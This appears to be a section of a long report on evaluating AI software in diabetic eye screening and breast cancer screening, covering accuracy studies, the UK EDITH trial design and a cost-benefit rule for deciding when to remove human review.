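
### Accuracy in English programmes

The later English evaluations concern other companies' products. Heydon and colleagues (2021) tested EyeArt on 30,405 episodes from three English programmes. Rudnicka and colleagues then compared eight products on 201,438 episodes from North East London. The Scottish product was among the 25 invited but did not take part. EyeArt appears in all three large English evaluations, so we can see how its accuracy changed across them.

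| Evaluation | Referable or ungradable cases that EyeArt flagged | Healthy cases that EyeArt flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tufail and colleagues, 2016 | 93.8% | about 80% |
| Heydon and colleagues, 2021 | 95.7% | 32% |
| Rudnicka and colleagues, 2025 | 97.8% | 26% |

EyeArt remained accurate and its false alarms fell sharply, though newer versions of the software and different patients both contributed to the change. Retmarker flagged 85.0% of the referable or ungradable cases in 2016 but 78.5% in 2025.

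Results differed far more among the eight products than they did for EyeArt between studies. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, by Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, used all the episodes from 2021 and 2022 and treated the final human grade as correct. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's published percentages and counts. "Severe" means pre-proliferative or proliferative disease.

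| Product | Healthy cases flagged | All episodes sent to a person | Referable cases cleared, per 1,000 screened | Severe cases cleared, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 61.4% | 73.5% | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| EyeArt | 26.4% | 48.5% | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| EyeCheckup AI | 50.6% | 64.9% | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| OphtAI | 13.2% | 34.1% | 12.4 | 0.7 |
| DRISTi | 38.9% | 49.8% | 15.6 | 0.5 |
| Remidio | 8.6% | 28.3% | 15.8 | 0.5 |
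| MONA | 4.3% | 22.8% | 19.2 | 0.6 |
| Retmarker | 18.2% | 32.7% | 19.8 | 0.9 |

Most of the referable cases that the software cleared had mild retinopathy with signs of damage near the macula. The programme would have rechecked many of these people within six months instead of sending them straight to hospital. Among 18,887 people with referable disease and good eyesight, each product cleared between 5 and 24 who needed an urgent hospital referral.

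Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight products did at least as well as the first human graders on severe disease. That conclusion depends on crediting the graders only with the cases they called referable, which were 95.4% of pre-proliferative cases and 95.8% of proliferative cases. Every product flagged at least as large a share. But a first grader who records any disease at all sends the photographs on to someone else. If those cases count too, the graders caught 99.4% and 98.4%, and only EyeArt and NEC beat them on both.

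The comparison also favours the human graders, as the evaluators acknowledge. Nobody rechecks about nine in ten of the photographs that a first grader calls clear. If the software correctly flags disease in one of these, the results show a false alarm for the software and a correct answer for the grader who missed the disease.

Sensitivity for severe disease was similar across ethnic groups for all eight products, in a programme where 32% of the people screened were White, 17% Black and 39% South Asian. False alarm rates varied more between groups. EyeArt flagged 35.8% of White people without referable disease and 48.1% of Black people without it. For DRISTi the figures were 54.4% and 37.8%. In a mostly White area, EyeArt would probably send fewer cases to staff than it did in North East London, while DRISTi would send more. An area with older patients should expect more false alarms from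 most products and more missed cases from some.

Such differences had already led Zhelev, Peters and colleagues to advise using results from other countries only to choose which products to test. They gave this advice in *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2021), their earlier review for the committee. The same advice is sensible within England, because North East London is a single programme and only eight of the 25 invited companies agreed to a public comparison. Thresholds may also need resetting for each make of camera, as they did for mammography machines.

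### Removing the first human grader

Scotland added software as a step before its human graders. The proposal that the committee received in 2024 would go further and replace England's first human grader with software, so flagged photographs would go straight to the second grader. The two arrangements affect the remaining staff differently, even with the same software.

The table gives estimates of them for EyeArt, based on the North East London counts. The estimates assume that first graders give the final grade and that a person still checks 10% of the photographs the software clears, and they leave out the senior graders who settle disagreements and confirm referrals.

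| Arrangement | First-grader readings per 100 episodes | Second-grader readings per 100 episodes | Share of second graders' cases that are referable |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only, as in England now | 100 | 37 | 30% |
| EyeArt before the first grader | 54 | 30 | 36% |
| EyeArt instead of the first grader | 0 | 54 | 22% |

Replacing the first grader saves more labour, about 60% of these readings compared with about 40%. But the second graders would have nearly 50% more cases than they have now, and more of those cases would be harmless. With NEC's software, only about 16% would be referable. Because of the prevalence effect, second graders' accuracy may differ from what it is in the current system. Stored photographs can't settle this, just as stored mammograms couldn't.

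The committee's 2026 review found no study that replaced the first human grader with software, kept the human second graders and arbitrators, and compared the accuracy of the final grades with that of the all-human pathway. It also found no relevant randomised trial from the UK or similar countries. Four before-and-after studies from Spain and the United States measured outcomes such as referrals and attendance, but none measured sight or used a pathway like the British one.

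LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports a randomised trial in Tanzania, in which people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist follow-up appointment. The trial does not show what would happen to people in an English programme if nobody looked at their photographs.

England can therefore conclude less from the Scottish evidence than fifteen years of routine use might suggest. The evidence showed that the software could run on English photographs in one service, but another English test then failed. It is good evidence of that software's accuracy in South London, but not of the accuracy of the newer products England is considering. Scotland never ran a randomised comparison of sight loss with and without a human first grader, so its evidence does not show how the software affects patients'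 outcomes. Scotland's long use of the software does show that a national programme can be organised around it.

### The current position in England

In 2021, the UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in diabetic eye screening* concluded that more research was needed before the programme could introduce the software. The external review that year had judged one version of EyeArt safe and cost-effective, but the evidence as a whole insufficient for widespread use.

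The UK National Screening Committee still did not recommend automated grading when it opened a consultation in May 2026 (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The consultation closed on 3 August, and the committee planned to consider the responses before updating its recommendation. According to the new review, some products had met the standard for accuracy, but none had met the standards for clinical effect or value for money. The review found enough evidence to try the better products in working English clinics, either before the first grader or in place of that grader.

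The reviewers suggest raising the 10% check of cleared photographs, at least temporarily, during such a trial. The North East London figures support this. EyeArt cleared about 20 severe cases there over two years, so a random 10% check would have found about two of them. A clinic relying on that check alone could take years to notice that its software was missing more severe disease than expected.

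## Deciding whether to remove review: the UK's EDITH trial and programmes that did not wait

The UK has chosen to run its own randomised trial before software takes over any reader's work in breast screening. Scotland's eye screening programme stopped having people check clear photographs based on accuracy studies, and the Capital Region of Denmark removed a reader from most mammograms before MASAI reported any results. Administrators in all three places had to judge whether a reviewer prevents enough errors to justify the cost.

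### The design of EDITH

The investigators in the UK's EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres, according to the trial's entry in the public ISRCTN register, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). They randomly assign each clinic day at each centre to one of three arrangements, in equal shares.

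| Arrangement | Human readers | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | Two | Nothing |
| AI as second reader | One | Looks afterwards for cancers the reader may have missed |
| AI triage | One if the software rates cancer unlikely, two if likely | Rates every examination first, and the readers see its rating |

When the readers, or the reader and the software, disagree about recalling a woman, a third expert or a panel decides. In the triage arrangement, examinations with a very high score always go to this arbitration. A person looks at every image in all three arrangements. According to ISRCTN, at least two people will make the final decisions about cancer. This presumably means decisions to recall, since only one person reads an image that the software rates low.

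The software can't process some mammograms, such as those of women with breast implants. Two people read these as usual, but the trial still counts the women under the reading arrangement they were randomly assigned. The trial therefore measures what a programme would get in practice, including the software's failures.

EDITH has two main outcomes. The investigators want the AI arrangements to find at least 1 extra cancer per 1,000 women, a figure they chose to match MASAI, and to recall no more than 2 extra women per 1,000. These targets are harder to meet than they look because every cancer found at screening is also a recall, so finding one extra cancer per 1,000 women uses half of the recall allowance.

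Chance variation further reduces the observed increase in recall that could pass. With about 220,000 women in each arrangement and a recall rate of 4.4%, typical of English centres, the usual 95% interval extends about 1.2 per 1,000 either side of the result. The observed increase would have to stay below about 0.8 per 1,000 for the whole interval to fit under the limit. In MASAI the increase was about 1.5 per 1,000, so an arrangement that repeated that result exactly would probably fail EDITH's recall test.

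The detection test is also strict if the investigators apply it as registered, with a null hypothesis that the gain is below 1 per 1,000. If the true gain were 1.4 per 1,000, as in MASAI, the confidence interval would typically run from about 0.85 to 1.95. The investigators could then conclude that AI support finds more cancers, but not that it finds at least one more per 1,000.

EDITH's main analysis takes place when recruitment ends. The final analysis will cover interval cancers, after every woman has had another screen or more than three years of follow-up. British services see about 2.9 interval cancers per 1,000 women over three years, so each arrangement should have around 640, compared with fewer than 100 per group in MASAI. If AI support reduced interval cancers by 12%, EDITH would have about a 60% chance of confirming the reduction.

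### The delayed start

The government announced the trial in February 2025, in the Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*. Officials wrote that the technology lets one specialist do the work of two "safely and efficiently", a claim the trial has yet to test. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that five AI platforms would be in use from April 2025. When the trial was registered in November 2025, the planned start was 1 May 2026.

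The first women joined the EDITH trial in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* dates the launch to 23 November. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* lists Cambridge as the first of 30 sites, with the others opening over the following months. Sian Taylor-Phillips of the University of Warwick, one of the two lead investigators, says the team has tested four AI systems for accuracy and will use them. NHS England does not name the products.

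If recruitment takes the three years that NHS England expects, it will end in late 2029, and the last interval cancers will appear in late 2032. By then the manufacturers will probably have replaced the software versions tested in the trial, as happened with the version tested in MASAI.

### What 30 centres can show

Because every centre uses all three arrangements, researchers can compare AI-supported and ordinary reading by the same staff, on the same machines, among women from the same area. They can then measure how much the effect varies between centres and calculate a prediction interval for a new centre. This was not possible in MASAI, which had a single reading unit.

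The variation in cancer detection will still be hard to measure. An average centre contributes about 7,300 women to each arrangement, and about 60 in each will have a cancer found. The 95% interval for that centre's gain would extend almost 3 per 1,000 in each direction, three times the hoped-for gain, so a ranking of centres would mostly reflect chance. By a rough calculation, the true gains would need a standard deviation of about 1 per 1,000 across the 30 centres for the trial to have an even chance of detecting any difference between them. A narrow prediction interval could therefore mean only that the trial was too small to detect the variation.

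Comparing AI products is harder still. Each centre is randomly allocated one product, so the keenest centres can't all choose the same one. With five products, each would have had six centres; with four, each has seven or eight. The difference between two products' gains in detection would have a margin of error of about 1.5 cancers per 1,000 either way, before allowing for real differences between their centres.

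The make of mammography machine complicates this further. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 71% of the 115,973 English examinations came from Hologic machines, 22% from Siemens and 7% from GE. If the 30 centres have a similar mix, only about two of them mainly use GE machines, and at least two of the four products will process almost no GE images. The differences between machines in St Gallen suggest that the make matters.

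To fill the gap, the investigators plan to run the participating companies' systems on stored mammograms from EDITH in a separate study towards the end of the trial. They want to find out which product works best with each make of machine. The study will allow a proper comparison of accuracy because every product can read the same images, but it won't show how radiologists respond to a product they never used.

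EDITH also tests no arrangement without a human reader. It can show what a programme loses or gains by going from two readers to one, but not what would happen if nobody looked at the low-scoring images. The investigators could count the cancers that single readers find among those images, which would be about 30 at the rate in MASAI. Like MASAI's count, this would not be a randomised comparison.

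The same staff work under all three arrangements, so what they learn on AI days may change how they read on ordinary days, as may have happened to the Polish colonoscopy doctors. According to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), each centre also begins with a short set-up phase in which two people read every mammogram and may consider the AI result too. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the control group's readers will all have used the software. However, the investigators plan to record readers' experience, session length and time spent, which will let them look for effect modifiers that most trials never measure.

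The choice of centres may also affect how well the results apply elsewhere. The registration lists 21 centres, all in England, although the plan is to include all four UK nations. About half are university or teaching hospital trusts. A small unit that struggles to recruit staff may differ from these centres in ways that random assignment within them can't correct.

### The British studies before the trial

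Most of the British evidence from before EDITH comes from three large studies of stored mammograms, in which researchers combined the readers' original opinions with the software's output.

*Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) reports the ARIES study, which used 306,839 examinations from Gateshead, Devon and north London. The software took the second reader's place whenever it agreed with the first reader, and a second person read the rest. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) used 275,900 examinations from three English centres and one Hungarian organisation, each using mainly one of four makes of machine. The AIMS (AI in Mammography Screening) team tested Google's software on the 115,973 examinations already mentioned.

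| Study | Cancers found per 1,000, two people → one person and AI | Change in human reading |
|---|---|---|
| ARIES | 8.1 → 8.0 | 42.5% less |
| Sharma and colleagues, English centres | 8.8 → 8.6 | 30.0% to 44.8% less across all sites |
| AIMS | 8.7 → 10.2 | 32.1% less reader time |

Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies over whether detection would fall slightly or rise by a sixth comes from how they count cancers. Women whom the readers did not recall in 2018 had no further tests, so in ARIES the software could lower the total but had almost no chance of raising it. The AIMS researchers followed women for 39 months and credited the software with flagging cancers that appeared later. They also appear to have counted these cancers before any arbitration panel had reviewed the software's flags. A panel would have rejected some of these flags, as the software marked the exact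 spot in only 58% of the future interval cancers it flagged.

The loss in ARIES is still a useful estimate of what the second reader adds when the software agrees with the first. It was 0.12 cancers per 1,000 women overall, and between 0.08 and 0.19 in the three centres. Skipping those second readings would have saved roughly 850 readings per 1,000 women, or about 7,000 for each cancer lost. In the AIMS study, one person and the software together missed 40 cancers that two people had found (about 0.3 per 1,000) and found 231 that two people had missed.

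The ARIES centres saved similar amounts of labour (41% to 44%), but the effect on recalls varied much more. Recalls fell by 4.8 per 1,000 women in north London and by 0.4 in Gateshead, where readers already recalled few women. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern between countries, with recalls staying at 3.8% in the English centres and falling from 9.2% to 7.8% in Hungary.

Both ARIES and the multi-vendor study could have met their non-inferiority criteria despite a fairly large loss in cancer detection. The multi-vendor study, by Sharma and colleagues, set its margin at 10% of the detection rate. At 8.8 cancers per 1,000, a programme could detect almost 0.9 fewer per 1,000 and still pass, a loss nearly as large as the gain EDITH is aiming for. The margin in ARIES was 5%, or about 0.4 per 1,000.

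Employees of the companies that made the software co-wrote all three papers. More importantly, as in the other simulations on stored mammograms, nobody acted on the software's opinion. The studies are good grounds for running a trial of AI as second reader, but they can't replace one.

### Places that went ahead

Denmark's Capital Region has the most direct experience of removing a reader from routine screening without running its own randomised trial. The best argument for its decision is that waiting also harms women. The gap between screens was growing, and a programme that falls behind schedule finds cancers later. Reducing the number of readings relieves that pressure immediately. The region also kept a senior radiologist on every examination.

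Its weak point is that everybody switched to the new arrangement on the same day, so nobody can separate the software's effect from the effect of the longer gap. If the region had kept a random tenth of women on double reading, it would have had a fair comparison at little cost.

Other Swedish regions have a stronger case for adopting the MASAI arrangement without repeating the trial. They follow the same national screening policy, and Gommers and colleagues conclude that programmes may consider the method. A neighbouring region would mainly need to check that its machines and software version behave as they did in MASAI, and that its radiologists are experienced enough to read alone. It would still be assuming that sixteen readers in Malmö represent its own staff, though a British or American programme would have to make a larger assumption.

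European specialists are divided. In ESMO Daily Reporter's *Will AI reshape breast cancer screening?*, the oncologist Suzette Delaloge argues that people expect most from AI in second reading, but that nobody has formally demonstrated its value there. She looks to the British trial for an answer. MASAI doesn't fully answer her objection, because it tested triage and kept two human readers for the riskiest examinations. She suggests that AI may be more useful earlier, to identify high-risk women and offer them tailored screening. Denmark's national guidelines require a person to read every mammogram.

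Most clinics in the United States have only one reader per mammogram, so removing a reader would leave no human check. The Food and Drug Administration allowed some cervical smears to go without human review but has not cleared Transpara to read mammograms alone. American clinics have instead kept the reader and added software. The argument for this is that no patient loses a human check, so the worst outcome should be some extra cost and false alarms. The earlier generation of software shows that this outcome can be common. Sharma and colleagues note that over 83% of American facilities adopted computer-aided detection before studies questioned whether it helped.

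Another option is to allow use while collecting evidence, as NICE did for colonoscopy software in England. Patients get any benefit sooner, but the evidence is limited by the quality of the comparison group, and there is no comparison group if every hospital uses the product.

The UK is waiting because its programme is so large, with 2.1 million screens a year. MASAI's pessimistic limit, at Swedish rates, is an increase of 0.32 interval cancers per 1,000 women. In the UK that would mean about 670 more a year, spread across so many centres that no single one would notice. According to unwire.hk's *英啟動全球最大 AI 乳癌普查試驗 測試多數影像改由一名專科覆核* (2026), the Cambridge hospitals say that the NHS will change its practice only if the new way proves as safe and effective as the current one.

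If MASAI's results held in the UK, each year of delay would mean about 1.9 million avoidable readings and about 2,900 cancers that women could have learned about earlier. In LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, says that more than a fifth of breast radiologists will retire by 2030. EDITH's interval cancer results are due after those retirements.

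### A rule for the decision

An administrator who has a trial result and a target setting should remove review only if

extra misses per 1,000 cases × cost of a miss < saving per 1,000 cases

Extra misses are the errors that review now prevents. The saving is the reviewers' time plus the cost of the false alarms they cause, minus the cost of any extra software. The administrator should do this calculation with the average effect from the trials, then again with the pessimistic end of the prediction interval.

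Suppose trials in other offices show that removing review causes an average of 0.5 extra misses per 1,000 cases, with a prediction interval that reaches 2.0. A miss costs €20,000, and removing review saves €15,000 per 1,000 cases.

| | Extra misses per 1,000 | Cost of the misses | Saving | Result of removing review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | €10,000 | €15,000 | €5,000 better |
| Upper limit | 2.0 | €40,000 | €15,000 | €25,000 worse |

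Removing review is worthwhile at the average effect but not at the upper limit, because its benefits and harms balance at 0.75 extra misses per 1,000. If the true effects at different sites are normally distributed around 0.5, about 37% of sites are above 0.75 and would do worse by removing review.

Some people would not accept that the upper limit should count. A ministry deciding for 100 such offices would get better results overall by removing review everywhere, even though about 37 offices would do worse. Relying on the upper limit also favours keeping review when the evidence is weak, because fewer trials give a wider interval, so a useless review step could survive for years if nobody had studied it well.

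The losses from removing review are hard to see and hard to undo. Once nobody checks the cleared cases, the office stops finding out what it has missed, and if it has let its reviewers go, it can't quickly get them back. The office also keeps the savings, while in screening the harm falls on patients who had no say in the decision. These are good reasons for a single site to take the upper limit seriously, though they are weaker where mistakes come to light quickly and the office can reverse the decision.

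The cost of a miss is usually the most disputed number, but an administrator can calculate the break-even cost instead of fixing a figure in advance. In the example, removing review saves money on average if a miss costs less than €30,000 (€15,000 ÷ 0.5), and saves money even at the upper limit for extra misses if a miss costs less than €7,500. People who put the cost below €7,500 or above €30,000 can decide without a better estimate of the extra misses. Between those figures, the decision depends on how much risk the office will take, or on finding out more about its own site.

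If the office could learn its own true figure before deciding, it would remove review only if that figure was below 0.75. Under the same normal curve, this knowledge would raise the average value of the decision from €5,000 to about €8,900 per 1,000 cases. An office with 50,000 cases a year could gain almost €200,000 a year from a perfect local test. Real tests are imperfect, so they are worth less, but a few months of checking would often pay for itself.

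### Steps between full review and none

The easiest local test is to run the algorithm on live cases without showing reviewers its output, while people make every decision as before. The AIMS team did this with 9,266 women at 12 screening sites in London between November 2023 and February 2024. They had set the software's thresholds using images from about 2016. Within two weeks they saw that it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Newer machines, readers who had become more selective and a different mix of women all seem to have contributed to the gap.

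An unseen run also tests whether the software works with a service's existing systems. The AIMS team learned that the national computer system could not receive the software's results, and eight of the nine services they interviewed still used paper to manage the reading process. An unseen run can't quickly show how many cancers the software misses. The AIMS researchers estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes 150 to 200 cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, for each group of women a programme wants to check.

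The AIMS researchers aimed to keep the software's recall rate within 2 percentage points of the first reader's, and adjusted the threshold after the first two weeks. At one service this brought the rate down to 6.7%, just within the target. At the other it was still 10%, more than 5 points above the human readers, so one adjustment was not enough. Before ARIES, the researchers checked the thresholds on a separate random sample of women from each centre, which avoids judging the software on the cases used to tune it.

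However, recall rates are only an indirect measure of accuracy. If the number of cancers has gone up, raising the threshold until the software flags the expected number of women will cause it to miss some. In London, the women screened after the adjustment had more cancers than those screened before it, and rates varied considerably from week to week. A programme should look for a cause, such as a new machine, before it moves the threshold.

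After that, a programme can withdraw review in stages, starting where a mistake would do the least harm. In Aberdeen, the software was first used live to add a check, which only readers with at least five years' experience carried out. Later, the software could replace the second reader when its result matches the first reader's decision not to recall a woman. One version of the ARIES simulation did this and would have saved about 40% of reading. The programme could then move to single reading for low scores, with a cautious cutoff at first, as in Denmark.

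The length of each stage should depend on what the programme needs to see before moving on. Changes in the share of cases flagged show up within weeks, and changes in recall within months. Counting interval cancers takes the full screening interval, which is three years in the UK. A programme that moves to a new stage every six months is relying only on flagging and recall. A programme should also keep enough trained reviewers to go back, which will be difficult in a specialty where many are about to retire.

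The last safeguard is to keep review for a random share of the cases that would otherwise skip it. Suppose the invented office with 50,000 cases a year removes review but still sends a random 10% to reviewers, mixed in with their other work so that they can't tell which cases are checks. The misses they catch in these 5,000 cases let the office estimate how many they would have caught in the rest. If the true figure is 0.5 per 1,000, they should catch two or three a year, and if it is 2.0, about ten.

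The office could agree in advance to restore review if the reviewers catch six or more in a year. If the true figure is 0.5 extra misses per 1,000, this would happen by chance about 4% of the time. At 2.0, it would happen 93% of the time. At 1.0, which is already bad enough to make removal a mistake, the reviewers would reach six in the first year only about 38% of the time, so the office should add up the results over several years.

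Reviewing 5,000 cases takes €75,000 of the saving, but at the average effect it also prevents misses worth €50,000, so the check has a net cost of €25,000 a year. Without it, an office at the pessimistic limit would lose €1.25 million a year and might never find out. The cases need to be chosen at random, because staff choosing for themselves will pick the ones that look suspicious, and the misses they find will be a poor guide to the cases they left alone.
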